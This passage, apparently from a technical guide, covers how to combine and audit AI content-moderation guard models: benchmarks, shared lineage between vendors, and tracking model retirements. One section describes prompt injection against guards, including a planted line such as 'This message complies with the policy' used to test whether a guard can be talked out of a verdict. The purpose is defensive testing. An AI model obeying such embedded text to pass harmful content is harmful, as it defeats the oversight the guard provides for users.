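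Harsh and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard "NIST category-specific policy prompts", named after the US standards institute whose risk framework they used. They defined the eight categories themselves, including harassment, profanity and threats. They don't print the policy text, so readers can't check whether it required the guard to flag a rude sentence fragment. The guard caught only 9% of the profanity, which could mean that it failed to apply the policy or that the policy was too narrow.

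Mistral's results suggest that the set-up caused much of the problem. The model card for Mistral's own guard, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, reports scores for gpt-oss-safeguard with reasoning set to high. On HarmBench, gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 94.5%, not far above the 89% in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues. On RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic prompts, it had an F1 of 83.9%, compared with 31% on RealToxicityPrompts in the Harsh benchmark. The two toxicity tests contain different items, so the comparison is rough, but a guard that couldn't recognise toxic text would be unlikely to score 84% on either.

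The labels alone don't explain the poor result. With the stricter toxicity cut-off of 0.7, gpt-oss-safeguard still caught just 33%. It also missed 46 of the 257 explicit harmful requests in HarmBench and StrongREJECT, all of which WildGuard caught. DynaGuard, which also follows a written policy, caught 67% of unsafe prompts overall, so following a policy doesn't by itself make a guard miss this much. GuardReasoner caught 51%, but the researchers had told it to answer in one word, which removed the reasoning it was built to do.

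### Other evaluations

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes its set-up more fully. The company, which tests AI models, ran guards on 7,232 prompts and published every instruction it gave them. Its policy for gpt-oss-safeguard lists nine kinds of harm, exempts harmless mentions of sensitive topics, and includes six examples. Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guards were among those tested, but says it did the analysis independently.

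The guards still applied different rules. The standard prompt for Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, an earlier NVIDIA guard, has 22 categories, including profanity, misinformation and unauthorised advice. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard includes none of these three. If only NVIDIA's guard flagged a conspiracy theory, both guards could be following their instructions.

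Artificial Analysis ran three guards with reasoning on and off: the same NVIDIA model, NVIDIA's newer Nemotron 3.5 and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1. This is a good way to measure what reasoning adds, because the model and rules stay the same.

In October 2026, the business software company Red Hat published *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, 2026). The paper compares a family of models called Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety, cost and delay. Because the comparison includes Red Hat's products, deployers should repeat it on their own messages before relying on it.

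### Do policy-following guards miss different things?

The best argument for adding a guard that reads a written policy is that it can catch harms that the existing guard's taxonomy leaves out. In the earlier example, 20% of harmful messages fall outside a guard's taxonomy, and the guard misses 10% of the rest. Adding a second guard with the same taxonomy leaves a joint miss rate of 20.8%. If the deployer instead adds a policy-following guard with rules for all of these harms, and it independently misses 20% of each kind, the joint miss rate falls to 5.6%, even though the new guard is twice as likely as the old one to miss a harm that both cover.

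A policy can also include context that a fixed taxonomy leaves out. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) gives the example of content that is acceptable in a cybersecurity research tool but harmful on a mental health platform. A fixed-category guard gives the same verdict in both places unless the deployer changes its threshold.

But a policy-following guard can share a base model or training data with an ordinary one. DynaGuard has the same base model as Qwen3Guard and some of the same training data as WildGuard. Calvi and colleagues trained Shieldstral mostly on public safety datasets, which other guard makers use too. They removed items that another language model labelled differently. This removes many wrong labels, but also correctly labelled items that the other model got wrong, so Shieldstral may have trained on fewer items of that kind.

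Reasoning guards can also inherit errors from a teacher. According to Islam and colleagues, developers often give a larger model the prompt and the correct label and ask it to justify that label. The guard then learns from arguments for a conclusion chosen in advance, and picks up any biases the teacher has. Their own guard avoids this by learning from its base model's reasoning, but that base model is Llama 3.1 8B, which NVIDIA and Meta also use for guards. GuardReasoner was also misled by the refusal phrases that misled WildGuard, despite its reasoning.

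Judging by lineage alone, gpt-oss-safeguard looks like a better model to pair with most open guards, because OpenAI built it on its own gpt-oss models. OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts.

Two policy-following guards given the same policy text share any flaws in that text. *SingGuard* (2026) notes that its guard may label a risk safe if the current policy doesn't cover it. If the deployer leaves a risk out of the policy, both guards have that gap in coverage, however different their models are.

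The published results don't settle how much the guards' errors overlap. Mistral, Artificial Analysis and Harsh and colleagues report separate scores for each guard, not how many items two guards both missed. In Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, Qwen3Guard missed 27.4% of threats and gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 11.4%, so adding gpt-oss-safeguard would catch at most about two fifths of the threats that Qwen3Guard missed, and possibly none. On the StrongREJECT requests, Qwen3Guard missed 70 and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 26, so adding gpt-oss-safeguard would catch at least 44 of the 70. Adding WildGuard, a fixed-category guard, would catch all 70. The evidence therefore supports using a policy-following guard to cover harms missing from the first guard's categories, but not assuming that it will do better than another fixed-category guard on harms that both cover.

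### One request under two wordings

*Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j*, a tutorial by the software developer Eisele (2026), gives a useful example of a borderline request: "Write a credential-stuffing simulation plan for our isolated training lab." Credential stuffing means trying passwords stolen from one website on accounts at another. Security teams simulate it to test their defences, and criminals do it to break into accounts.

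A deployer could write the rule in either of these ways (both wordings are invented):

- **Wording 1:** "Flag any request for help using stolen or guessed passwords to enter accounts."
- **Wording 2:** "Flag requests for help entering accounts without permission. Allow tests on systems that the user's organisation owns."

Under wording 1, a guard should flag the request, because the plan involves stolen passwords. This would be a false alarm if the user is a security engineer. Under wording 2, the guard should allow it, because the user mentions "our" lab. But the guard can't check who owns the lab, so if the user is a criminal, two guards with wording 2 would both miss the request while applying the rule correctly.

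Eisele's solution is to make the security assistant and the public support assistant separate products, each with its own policy. The security assistant's policy states that authorised engineers use the assistant in a controlled lab. The deployer can then establish permission through the login system, so the guard doesn't have to accept a user's claim to be authorised.

A third version, "Security testing is usually allowed", would be worse than either because it doesn't specify when testing isn't allowed. OpenAI advises against words such as "usually" and "generally", and recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person.

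### Long policies, unstable verdicts and hijacking

A longer policy can cover more cases, but it can also make the guard less accurate. OpenAI's early tests suggest that gpt-oss-safeguard works best with 400 to 600 tokens, roughly a page of text, though it can give reasonable results with about 10,000. Adding more policies to the same request causes small but meaningful losses in accuracy. Mistral recommends one policy per question for Shieldstral, so checking ten policies separately takes ten calls. The deployer can instead list all the categories in the instruction and ask one broad question, but then the answer doesn't show which rule the content broke.

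Verdicts can also change when a guard checks the same message twice. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so a reasoning guard may reason differently the second time and reach a different conclusion. Both Artificial Analysis and Harsh and colleagues turned this randomness off. OpenAI doesn't report how often repeated verdicts differ, so a deployer should measure this by running a few hundred borderline items several times with the production settings.

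The guard's written reasoning helps find unclear rules, but it doesn't reliably show why the guard reached a verdict. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can misstate the policy the guard received. Islam and colleagues cite research in which a model's explanation seemed plausible but didn't reflect the real basis for its answer.

A guard that follows written instructions may also follow instructions hidden in the content it is judging. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make its models say "access granted" when the system message forbade it. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted in 51% of tests, compared with 64% for the general model it was made from. OpenAI tested the model as a chatbot rather than as a guard, so the rate in real moderation could be quite different. A deployer can test a guard for this weakness by adding a line such as "This message complies with the policy" to harmful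 items that the guard normally catches.

### Delay, cost and the order of the guards

Shieldstral produces a single token, but a reasoning guard may write hundreds before its verdict, so it is slower and costs more to run. In its 2025 announcement, OpenAI said safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of all computing in some recent launches. OpenAI reduces the cost by using small, fast classifiers to choose which content its internal reasoning tool should check. It also sometimes runs the tool in the background, so users don't have to wait and the system can still step in later.

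The first method can defeat the purpose of a second guard, because a policy-following guard that checks only what the first guard flagged can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first guard missed. The combination misses everything that either guard misses, just as it would under a rule that both must agree. OpenAI limits this loss by setting its first classifiers to catch nearly everything in a subject area. But if the first guard misses 2% and the second independently misses 30%, the two together miss about 31%, slightly more than the second guard would alone.

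To save money and still catch more, a deployer could block what the first guard flags and send the policy-following guard only some of what the first guard passes. The obvious choices are messages that scored just below the first guard's threshold and conversations on topics outside its taxonomy.

### An experiment to measure the overlap

A deployer could measure the overlap with two guards of each type and two wordings of one policy. Qwen3Guard and Nemotron Safety Guard could be the fixed-category guards, with gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral as the policy-following ones. All four have different base models.

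Someone lists the decisions the policy should produce, such as "block advice to buy a named share". Two people then each write a policy from the list without seeing the other's. Other people use the original list to label about 500 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, so that neither policy's wording determines the correct answers. The fixed-category guards classify every item once, and the policy-following guards do so once under each wording.

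| Pair | What its joint misses would show |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard and Nemotron | How much two fixed-category guards overlap |
| Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard | Whether a policy-following partner overlaps less |
| gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, same wording | How much two policy-following guards overlap when they share a text |
| gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, different wordings | Whether separate texts reduce that overlap |

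As in any overlap test, the deployer should first adjust the other guards so that their false-alarm rates match gpt-oss-safeguard's. The deployer should also report results separately for harms that the fixed-category guards cover and harms that they don't. Otherwise, a policy-following guard could appear to classify content more accurately when its policy only covers more kinds of harm.

Running gpt-oss-safeguard three times with each wording would show how much its verdicts vary by chance. Running Nemotron 3.5 with reasoning on and off, under the same policy, would show whether reasoning changes which items it misses.

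Suppose the two policy-following guards both miss the same 60 of the 500 harmful items when they are given the same policy wording, but only 40 when the wordings differ. If the number of joint misses varies by much less than 20 between repeated runs, the shared wording probably accounts for about 20 of them. The deployer could read the items that both guards missed only when they shared the wording and correct the rule, which would cost less than buying a third guard.

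## Checking whether a closed commercial service is independent

The maker of an open guard usually publishes at least part of its lineage, but the seller of a content-safety service may publish none. Two services with different names can run the same open guard, and one company can own two competing services. A deployer that wants a second, independent guard therefore has to check that it isn't the same as the first.

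### Different products that run the same guard

Some providers name the guard they use. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, sells a feature called Guardrails that screens messages between an application and an AI model. Guardrails runs Llama Guard 3 8B, according to Liao's post on the company's blog, *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, last updated on 27 August 2026, still lists Llama Guard 3. The company's firewall for AI applications also checks prompts with Llama Guard, according to Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*. A customer who used both products as separate layers of protection would probably be running the same guard twice.

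Other companies that describe what is inside their products include the data companies Databricks (in *Governance for model serving endpoints (legacy)*) and Snowflake, the German AI developer Aleph Alpha, OVHcloud and Microsoft. *Content Guard*, from the network security company F5, gives less detail.

| Product | What it runs, according to its provider |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare Guardrails | Llama Guard 3 8B |
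| Snowflake Cortex Guard | Llama Guard 3 |
| Aleph Alpha's guardrail service | Llama Guard 3 |
| Databricks' older safety filter | Llama Guard 2 8B |
| OVHcloud's moderation models | Qwen3Guard 0.6B and 8B |
| F5 Content Guard | A model "built with Llama", version not given |
| Azure OpenAI's built-in filter | Azure AI Content Safety |

Cloudflare's Guardrails and Snowflake's Cortex Guard both use Llama Guard 3, so a deployer who screened answers with both would be paying two companies for the same model. The results might still differ a little, because the services may run different sizes of the model (Snowflake doesn't disclose which it uses) and each company chooses its own settings. Adding Azure AI Content Safety to an assistant that already runs on Azure OpenAI would likewise duplicate Microsoft's filter.

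OVHcloud is the most open of these providers. Customers put the guard's full name in each request, so they know which model they are asking for. OVHcloud also publishes its own test results, in which both sizes of Qwen3Guard missed 20% of attacks. The false-alarm rate was 6% for the small model and 4% for the large one.

One seller can also offer guards from two makers. A sample configuration from the business software company SAP applies Azure AI Content Safety and Llama Guard 3 8B to the same prompt. Buying both through SAP would give a deployer more variety than buying Llama Guard 3 from both Cloudflare and Snowflake.

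### Different guards with the same owner

Larger security firms have been buying guard makers. The cybersecurity company Check Point has bought Lakera, whose guard caught more harmful Burmese prompts than Azure's or OpenAI's service. Check Point already sold an AI security product, GenAI Protect, according to ITdaily's *Check Point Acquires Lakera for Security from a(I) to Z*. A deployer who had been using both GenAI Protect and Lakera Guard now has one vendor instead of two.

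Check Point's purchase of Lakera didn't by itself make the two companies' products miss the same attacks. ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle* describes Lakera's collection of more than 80 million attack patterns, which suggests its guard had its own training data. But Check Point can now use that data in both products, or replace one with the other.

Google shows how different two services with one owner can be. It sells a text moderation service through Google Cloud, and its subsidiary Jigsaw makes Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues ran both on 50,000 online comments, half of them hateful. The Google Cloud service missed 2% of the hateful comments and flagged 58% of the harmless ones, while Perspective missed 21% and flagged 3%. Different thresholds can't explain all of this. Perspective gave a hateful comment a higher score than a harmless one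 about 97% of the time, compared with 67% for the Google Cloud service. (Jigsaw also published this set of comments, so Perspective may have had an advantage.)

### Getting the vendor to disclose its lineage

The strongest check is a written answer in the contract, because the vendor is then liable if the answer is false. The deployer needs the vendor's answers to four questions:

1. Which model does the service run, in which version, and which base model did it start from?
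2. Who or what labelled the training data, and did another company's model supply any of the labels?
3. Which other companies supply the guard or process the text?
4. Will the vendor tell the customer before any of these answers changes?

These cover most of a lineage record. A vendor that bought its training data may not know who labelled it. If so, the contract should also record that the vendor doesn't know.

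A vendor may refuse because it wants to protect trade secrets or avoid helping people evade its guard. Hartmann and colleagues cite Perspective as a counterexample because Jigsaw publishes information about the service's training data, performance and thresholds. If the vendor still refuses, an independent auditor can inspect the service under a confidentiality agreement. One auditor could examine both vendors' records and tell the deployer only where they overlap. With access to both models, the auditor could also compare their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), because a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to those of its base model. Unlike a contract, an inspection covers only the version the auditor saw.

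Published documentation is easy to check, but it is weaker evidence. Snowflake writes that Cortex Guard is "currently" built with Llama Guard 3, and Cloudflare warns that it may change the model behind Guardrails. A deployer should save a dated copy of the page and ask the vendor to confirm what it says.

Meta's licence can help identify guards based on Llama. According to a copy published by PaddleNLP, a language-software project, anyone who offers a product or service containing Llama must display "Built with Llama" prominently on a related website, interface or documentation page. F5's documentation carries this notice, which identifies the model family but not whether the product runs Llama Guard or a guard that F5 trained. A missing notice proves little, because a company might have overlooked the requirement, and guards based on Qwen or Mistral don't need one.

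The law is less help to a customer who wants to know a guard's lineage. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms, but Hartmann and colleagues note that this rule doesn't cover third-party moderation services such as Perspective. According to Liao, the EU's AI Act covers data governance and technical documentation. But customers can't necessarily see the documentation a company has to keep, so the Act isn't a reliable substitute for a contract term.

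### Comparing services from the outside

If the vendor won't disclose anything, the deployer can compare the service's mistakes with those of known open guards. Unusual mistakes are the most informative, as in Kaspersky's experiment with planted false detections. If only one open guard flags a harmless question about pruning roses, a service that also flags it may be running the same model.

The deployer should first check the service's terms. Software contracts commonly forbid reverse engineering, and some restrict the publication of benchmark results. A vendor could argue that trying to identify its model breaks such a term, so it is safest to get written permission before buying.

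The comparison then has five steps:

1. Choose a panel of open guards with different lineages, such as Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and WildGuard.
2. Collect about 10,000 plainly harmless messages on varied subjects. Harmful items that only one guard misses are useful too, but they are harder to collect.
3. Run the messages through the service with all its harm categories turned on, and through every guard on the panel.
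4. Where a panel guard returns a score, adjust its threshold until it flags about as many messages as the service does.
5. Pick out the messages that only one panel guard flags, and count how many of them the service flags too.

The test also needs two controls. The first is a service known to run Llama Guard 3, such as Cloudflare's, which should closely match the deployer's own copy. If it doesn't, the test is too weak to detect a common origin. The second is a guard with a documented separate origin, which shows how much overlap to expect from unrelated products.

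Some services limit customers to one query per second. At that speed, 10,000 messages take a little under three hours.

### An example with two services

Suppose a deployer tests two services, X and Y, in this way. Each flags 200 of the 10,000 harmless messages, as does each guard on the panel. (All the counts are invented.)

| Harmless messages | Number | Flagged by X | Flagged by Y |
|---|---|---|---|
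| Flagged only by Llama Guard 3 | 60 | 45 | 12 |
| Flagged only by one of the other four panel guards | 300 | 24 | 24 |
| Flagged by Llama Guard 3 and at least one other | 140 | 100 | 90 |
| All messages | 10,000 | 200 | 200 |

Overall agreement with Llama Guard 3 barely distinguishes the two services. X gives the same verdict on 98.9% of the messages and Y on 98.0%. Both rates are high because all three models pass nearly every message.

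The first two rows are more useful. X and Y each flag 8% of the unusual false alarms raised by the other four guards. At that rate, each would flag about 5 of the 60 messages that Llama Guard 3 flags and those four don't. X flags 45 of them, which is strong evidence that it runs Llama Guard 3 or a close relative. A deployer that already uses Llama Guard 3 should choose a different second guard unless the vendor can explain the result.

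Y is harder to judge. It flags 12 of the 60. If the true rate were 8%, that would happen by chance only about once in 400 tests. The cause could be a distant common ancestor, some shared training data or a similar harm taxonomy. The result justifies asking the vendor more questions, but it can't show which explanation is right.

The deployer should also compare X and Y directly, in case they share a closed model that isn't on the panel. Suppose each flags 20 of the roughly 9,400 messages that no panel guard flags. If they chose independently and at random, the chance of even one overlap would be about 4%. Twelve overlaps would suggest that the services have something in common. The deployer should still read those 12 messages, because an alarming word that appears in all of them could also explain the overlap.

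### How a common origin can stay hidden

A service can run the same model as an open guard and still appear different. Suppose a third service runs Llama Guard 3 with a higher threshold and flags only 100 of the 10,000 messages. It might flag just 10 of the 60 unusual ones, fewer than Y. Matching the thresholds in step 4 corrects for this, but not for other changes the vendor may have made, such as adding a word list or turning off some categories.

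Fine-tuning is a bigger problem because it can remove many of the original guard's odd mistakes while leaving its deeper weaknesses in place. A deployer who finds that two guards share few mistakes therefore can't conclude that they have separate lineages. The deployer has to test for each suspected weakness directly, for example by adding refusal phrases to harmful answers.

### Testing whether two services run the same model

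Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a more formal test for language models that generate text in *Model Equality Testing*. The test checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model with the same settings. The tester sends the same prompts to both services many times, with the same settings and some randomness in word choice, then measures how similar the answers are. In the version that worked best, the similarity of two answers depends on how many positions contain the same token or character.

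Write s_AA for the average similarity between two answers from service A, s_BB for two answers from service B, and s_AB for one answer from each. The distance between the services is:

distance = s_AA + s_BB − 2·s_AB

If the services run the same model, answers from A should resemble answers from B as much as answers from the same service resemble each other, so the distance should be near zero. If the similarities are 0.20, 0.22 and 0.195, for example, the distance is 0.03. To find out whether chance could produce that result, the tester pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance. Repeating this many times shows how often random groups are as far apart as the real ones.

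The test needs only about 10 answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts. In simulations with that many answers, it typically detected a changed model 77% of the time, where the change was a hidden watermark or a lower numerical precision. Precision matters because a provider can cut costs by storing a model's weights less exactly. The test was much weaker at detecting the smallest reduction in precision. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 produced different answers from the models Meta had released. Each test cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. (Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this.)

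None of these services was a guard. Most guards are harder to test this way because they return only a label, which contains far less information than a paragraph of text and may be the same every time. If a service lets customers control the randomness and returns the guard's own text, the deployer can run the test on borderline messages, where the verdict is most likely to vary. If the service returns a score, comparing scores is simpler. Two services whose scores match to several decimal places on hundreds of varied messages almost certainly run the same model.

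The test works well for checking whether a company that claims to sell Llama Guard 3 really does. It is much less useful for establishing independence, because two guards can fail the equality test even if one is a lightly modified copy of the other. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time after one pass through the data.

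The size of the distance between two services' answers doesn't establish whether they are independent either. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family usually gave similar answers, but two of OpenAI's own models were far apart, and the answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Passing the test doesn't prove that two models match, because the test failed to distinguish the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 about a quarter of the time.

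### How unrelated services can look alike

The opposite mistake is to treat similar errors as proof of a common origin. *Lost in Moderation*, published by Hartmann and colleagues in March 2025, shows that services from different companies can share many weaknesses. Hartmann's team sent about five million queries to five services: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator (a separate product from Azure AI Content Safety), Google Cloud's text moderation and Perspective.

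The test used four English collections of hateful and harmless text. Civil Comments contains long online comments and HateXplain contains short posts, and the hate in both is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which belittles a group without slurs or open abuse. People wrote the SBIC items, while a language model wrote many of the ToxiGen items. Each cell in the table gives the share of hateful items missed, then the share of harmless items flagged.

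| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8%, 8% | 20%, 44% | 25%, 13% | 52%, 7% |
| Google Cloud | 2%, 58% | 4%, 77% | 22%, 50% | 36%, 39% |
| OpenAI | 26%, 17% | 9%, 41% | 53%, 9% | about 54%, 6% |
| Microsoft | 28%, 20% | 10%, 61% | 42%, 32% | 64%, 16% |
| Perspective | 21%, 3% | 21%, 42% | 55%, 22% | 75%, 1% |

(The paper prints a miss rate of 33% for OpenAI on ToxiGen. That doesn't fit the accuracy of 70% in the same row, which implies about 54%.)

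All five services missed more implicit hate than explicit hate. On ToxiGen, Microsoft's service and Perspective must both have missed the same 39% or more of the hateful statements, even if their errors overlapped as little as possible. On HateXplain, every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts.

To find out why, the researchers changed only the group named in a sentence and compared the scores. They used 34 pairs of words on about 35,000 sentences. Every service gave higher hate scores to sentences about LGBTQIA+ people than to the same sentences about the majority group. The word "gay" alone raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a 0-to-1 scale. The effect was smaller for women and Black people, and sentences about Latinx people often scored lower than those about white people. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall.

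The researchers also estimated how much each word contributed to a service's mistakes, then read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. Neutral statements that merely named a group made up 15% to 27% of the false alarms at four of the services and 6% at Perspective. The services also flagged people arguing against hate speech, using African-American English or reclaiming a slur for their own group. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of each service's misses, while misspellings and negation caused few.

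Some of these mistakes could be labeling errors in the test sets. The researchers judged that 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms were hateful and that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses were not.

Two of these services might raise many of the same false alarms on harmless sentences about gay people without running the same model. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the services learned to associate the word "gay" with hate because it often appears in hateful text in training data. The panel comparison should therefore concentrate on messages that few guards flag.

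Other weaknesses appeared in only one service. On ToxiGen, Google Cloud's service scored a hateful statement about disabled people higher than a harmless one only 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing, compared with 93% for OpenAI's. Google Cloud's service also flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. A second service could clearly help for these groups, but blocking everything that either service flags would keep all of Google Cloud's false alarms.

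In an earlier audit, *Watching the Watchers*, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024) suspected that Amazon had trained its service on Jigsaw's comments because its accuracy on them was so high, at 92%. If so, Amazon's service shares training data with any other guard trained on Jigsaw's public collection. But every service except Google's also did best on these long, explicit comments, so they may be easier to classify.

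Neither audit establishes which base models the services use or who labelled their training data. Both report each service's errors separately, not how often services miss the same content. The results date from 2024 and cover only hate speech in English. Since all five services in *Lost in Moderation* classified the same collections, the researchers could calculate joint miss rates from the saved verdicts without new queries.

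## Keeping track of updates, retirements and outages

A joint miss rate applies to the versions of the two guards that were tested. If either vendor changes its model, the measurement may no longer hold. The deployer may not notice the change, because the service's web address and the format of its verdicts can stay the same. Vendors also retire guards, sometimes with about three weeks' notice, and any hosted guard can stop responding for an hour or more.

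Deployers who run an open guard on their own machines decide when to upgrade it, but those who use a hosted guard, even an open one, depend on the host's rules.

### Fixed versions and notice periods

Customers can call OpenAI's moderation model as "omni-moderation-latest", which is the newest version, or as "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", a fixed snapshot that keeps behaviour consistent, according to OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page. OpenAI also warns that it plans to upgrade the model "continuously", so deployers who set thresholds on its scores may have to adjust them.

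In practice, the model seems to have changed very little. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), dated 2 June, still describes the 2024 snapshot as the model the service uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* has one moderation entry between June and early November 2026, for a new way to request scores from the same model. A deployer who asked for "latest" has therefore probably had the same guard for two years, though OpenAI could have made a change it didn't list. Requesting the snapshot by name is free and protects better against unexpected changes.

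Hosts of open models give their customers less time. The table compares OpenAI's terms with those in Groq's *Model Deprecation*, Together AI's *Deprecations* and Microsoft's *Generative AI models maintenance policy*, which covers models hosted by Databricks. (Groq, like Together AI, runs open models for customers.)

| Host | Can the model change under the same name? | Notice before retirement | Where customers learn of changes |
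|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, with "latest" | At least 6 months for most models | Email, changelog, retirement list |
| Databricks | Yes | 3 months | Documentation, version history |
| Together AI | Yes, after 3 days' notice | 2 to 3 weeks | Email, retirement list |
| Groq | Yes, for some models | No minimum given | Email, retirement list |

OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons.

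Together AI redirects requests to a newer model only if it belongs to the same lineage and behaves similarly. Safety tuning counts as this kind of upgrade. It may be a minor change in a general chatbot, but it can alter which messages a guard flags. If a safety change noticeably affects outputs, though, Together AI treats the result as a new model, which customers must choose themselves. None of the redirects it listed in November 2026 involved a guard.

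When Databricks updates a model, the address stays the same, but the model name in each response changes to include the date. A deployer who saves that name with every verdict can find out when the guard changed.

### Guards that vendors have retired

Retirements are more common than silent updates, or at least easier to document. The table lists seven cases. The dates for OpenAI's older models come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and those for Perspective from Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Of the seven, only Perspective and Azure Content Moderator are still in service in December 2026.

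| Guard | Notice | End of service | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B on Groq | 28 days | 6 June 2025 | Llama Guard 4 |
| OpenAI's text-moderation models | 6 months | 27 October 2025 | omni-moderation |
| Llama Guard 3 8B on Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks under its policy | 23 December 2025 | Not given |
| Llama Guard 4 on Groq | 23 days | 5 March 2026 | gpt-oss-safeguard 20B |
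| Llama Guard 4 on Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks under its policy | 25 August 2026 | Not given |
| Perspective | At least 10 months | 31 December 2026 | None |
| Azure Content Moderator | About 3 years | 15 March 2027 | Azure AI Content Safety |

OpenAI retired three model names in October 2025, including "text-moderation-stable", so a name that suggests stability doesn't guarantee that a model will stay available. Its successor, omni-moderation, was a year old by then. It is built on GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). In November 2026, omni-moderation wasn't on OpenAI's list of planned retirements.

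Groq's second replacement required much more work than its first because gpt-oss-safeguard needs a written policy. Customers had 23 days to write one, adapt their software to a different output format and test the result.

Microsoft's customers have had far longer, but its pages give different retirement dates. One gives 15 March 2027 and Microsoft's *Content Moderator documentation* gives "by February 2027", so it is safer to plan for February. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the old service has a built-in list of offensive terms and the replacement doesn't, though customers can add their own. The old classifiers also support only English. Because the replacement works differently, a deployer who measured another guard's overlap with the old service would have to measure it again.

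Perspective's closure affects the most users. Jigsaw was processing about 500 million requests a day by 2021, according to the news site OODA Loop. Jigsaw now sees less demand for a separate toxicity tool and isn't directly helping users move to another. The closure also makes some research harder to extend. Harsh and colleagues took most of their benchmark's labels from Perspective scores, which won't be available for new text after December.

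Perspective and Azure Content Moderator are also two of the five services in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues. Only three of the ten possible pairs of those services will still be available to customers by mid-March 2027.

An open guard model usually remains available elsewhere after a host drops it. In August 2026, Cloudflare was still running Llama Guard 3, which Groq had dropped 14 months earlier. A deployer can move to another host or download the model, and should then get nearly the same errors. Testing after the move is still worthwhile because hosts' settings can differ.

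### How a retirement can leave two copies of one guard

Suppose a deployer paired Llama Guard 4 on Groq with gpt-oss-safeguard because the two had different makers and base models. In March 2026, Groq retired Llama Guard 4 and recommended gpt-oss-safeguard in its place. If the deployer followed that advice, both guards would be gpt-oss-safeguard, differing at most in size, settings and policy text.

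Something similar can happen across companies. Vettly's *Perspective API shutting down in 2026* offers Perspective's customers a replacement that runs on OpenAI's moderation service. A deployer who paired Perspective with OpenAI and accepted this offer would be running OpenAI's guard twice, under two brand names. Vettly's page is advertising, and there is no public count of customers who have switched.

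In the earlier example, two guards that independently miss 20% and 30% of harmful messages together miss 6%. If the vendor retires the better one and the deployer replaces it with a copy of the other, the joint miss rate rises to 30%, even though an invoice would still list two products.

Before accepting a replacement guard, the deployer should compare its lineage with that of the remaining guard and run both on the same items. The notice period is the best time to do this because the old guard is still available. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both the old and new models before switching. A deployer that combines guards should also send those requests to the remaining guard.

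### Building a regression set and a schedule

A deployer can detect most changes by repeatedly running the guardrails on a fixed, private set of labelled items, called a regression set. The items from the first overlap measurement are a good start. A set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items is large enough to detect fairly small changes.

1. **Save every result.** For each item, keep each guard's verdict, its score if there is one, and the model name in the response. Totals aren't enough, because the test depends on which items changed. After a shutdown, nobody can recreate the old guard's verdicts.
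2. **Run the set twice on the first day.** The number of verdicts that differ shows how much the guard varies by chance.
3. **Repeat weekly for each hosted guard.** Run it again when a vendor announces a change, and before and after any switch. An open guard on the deployer's own machines needs a new run only when its software, hardware or settings change.
4. **Check for retirements automatically.** OpenAI includes a shutdown date in its machine-readable model list when one applies. A model's presence in a catalogue is weaker evidence, since Together AI warns that models can remain listed after requests to them start to fail.

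OpenAI doesn't charge for its moderation model, and a full run of 2,000 items would take 20 minutes at the lowest limit in May 2026, which was 10,000 tokens a minute. This assumes 100 tokens an item, or 200,000 tokens in total.

The test set should stay outside any vendor's testing product. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would close its evaluation platform on 30 November, and customers who kept their tests there had to move them.

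The weekly test set is harder to keep private because a hosted guard receives every item. OpenAI trains its moderation model partly on information from users and on real-world data with identifying details removed. Deployers should check whether their contract lets the vendor train on what they send. They can also hold back a few hundred items and use them only once a year. If a guard improves on the weekly set but not on the held-back items, the vendor may have trained on the weekly set.

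### Testing whether a change is real

Suppose a guard missed 200 of the 1,000 harmful items last week and misses 240 this week. It newly misses 50 items and newly catches 10. McNemar's test, which Young used to compare different guards, can also compare one guard with its earlier self. Write b for the number newly missed and c for the number newly caught:

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (50 − 10)² / (50 + 10) ≈ 26.7

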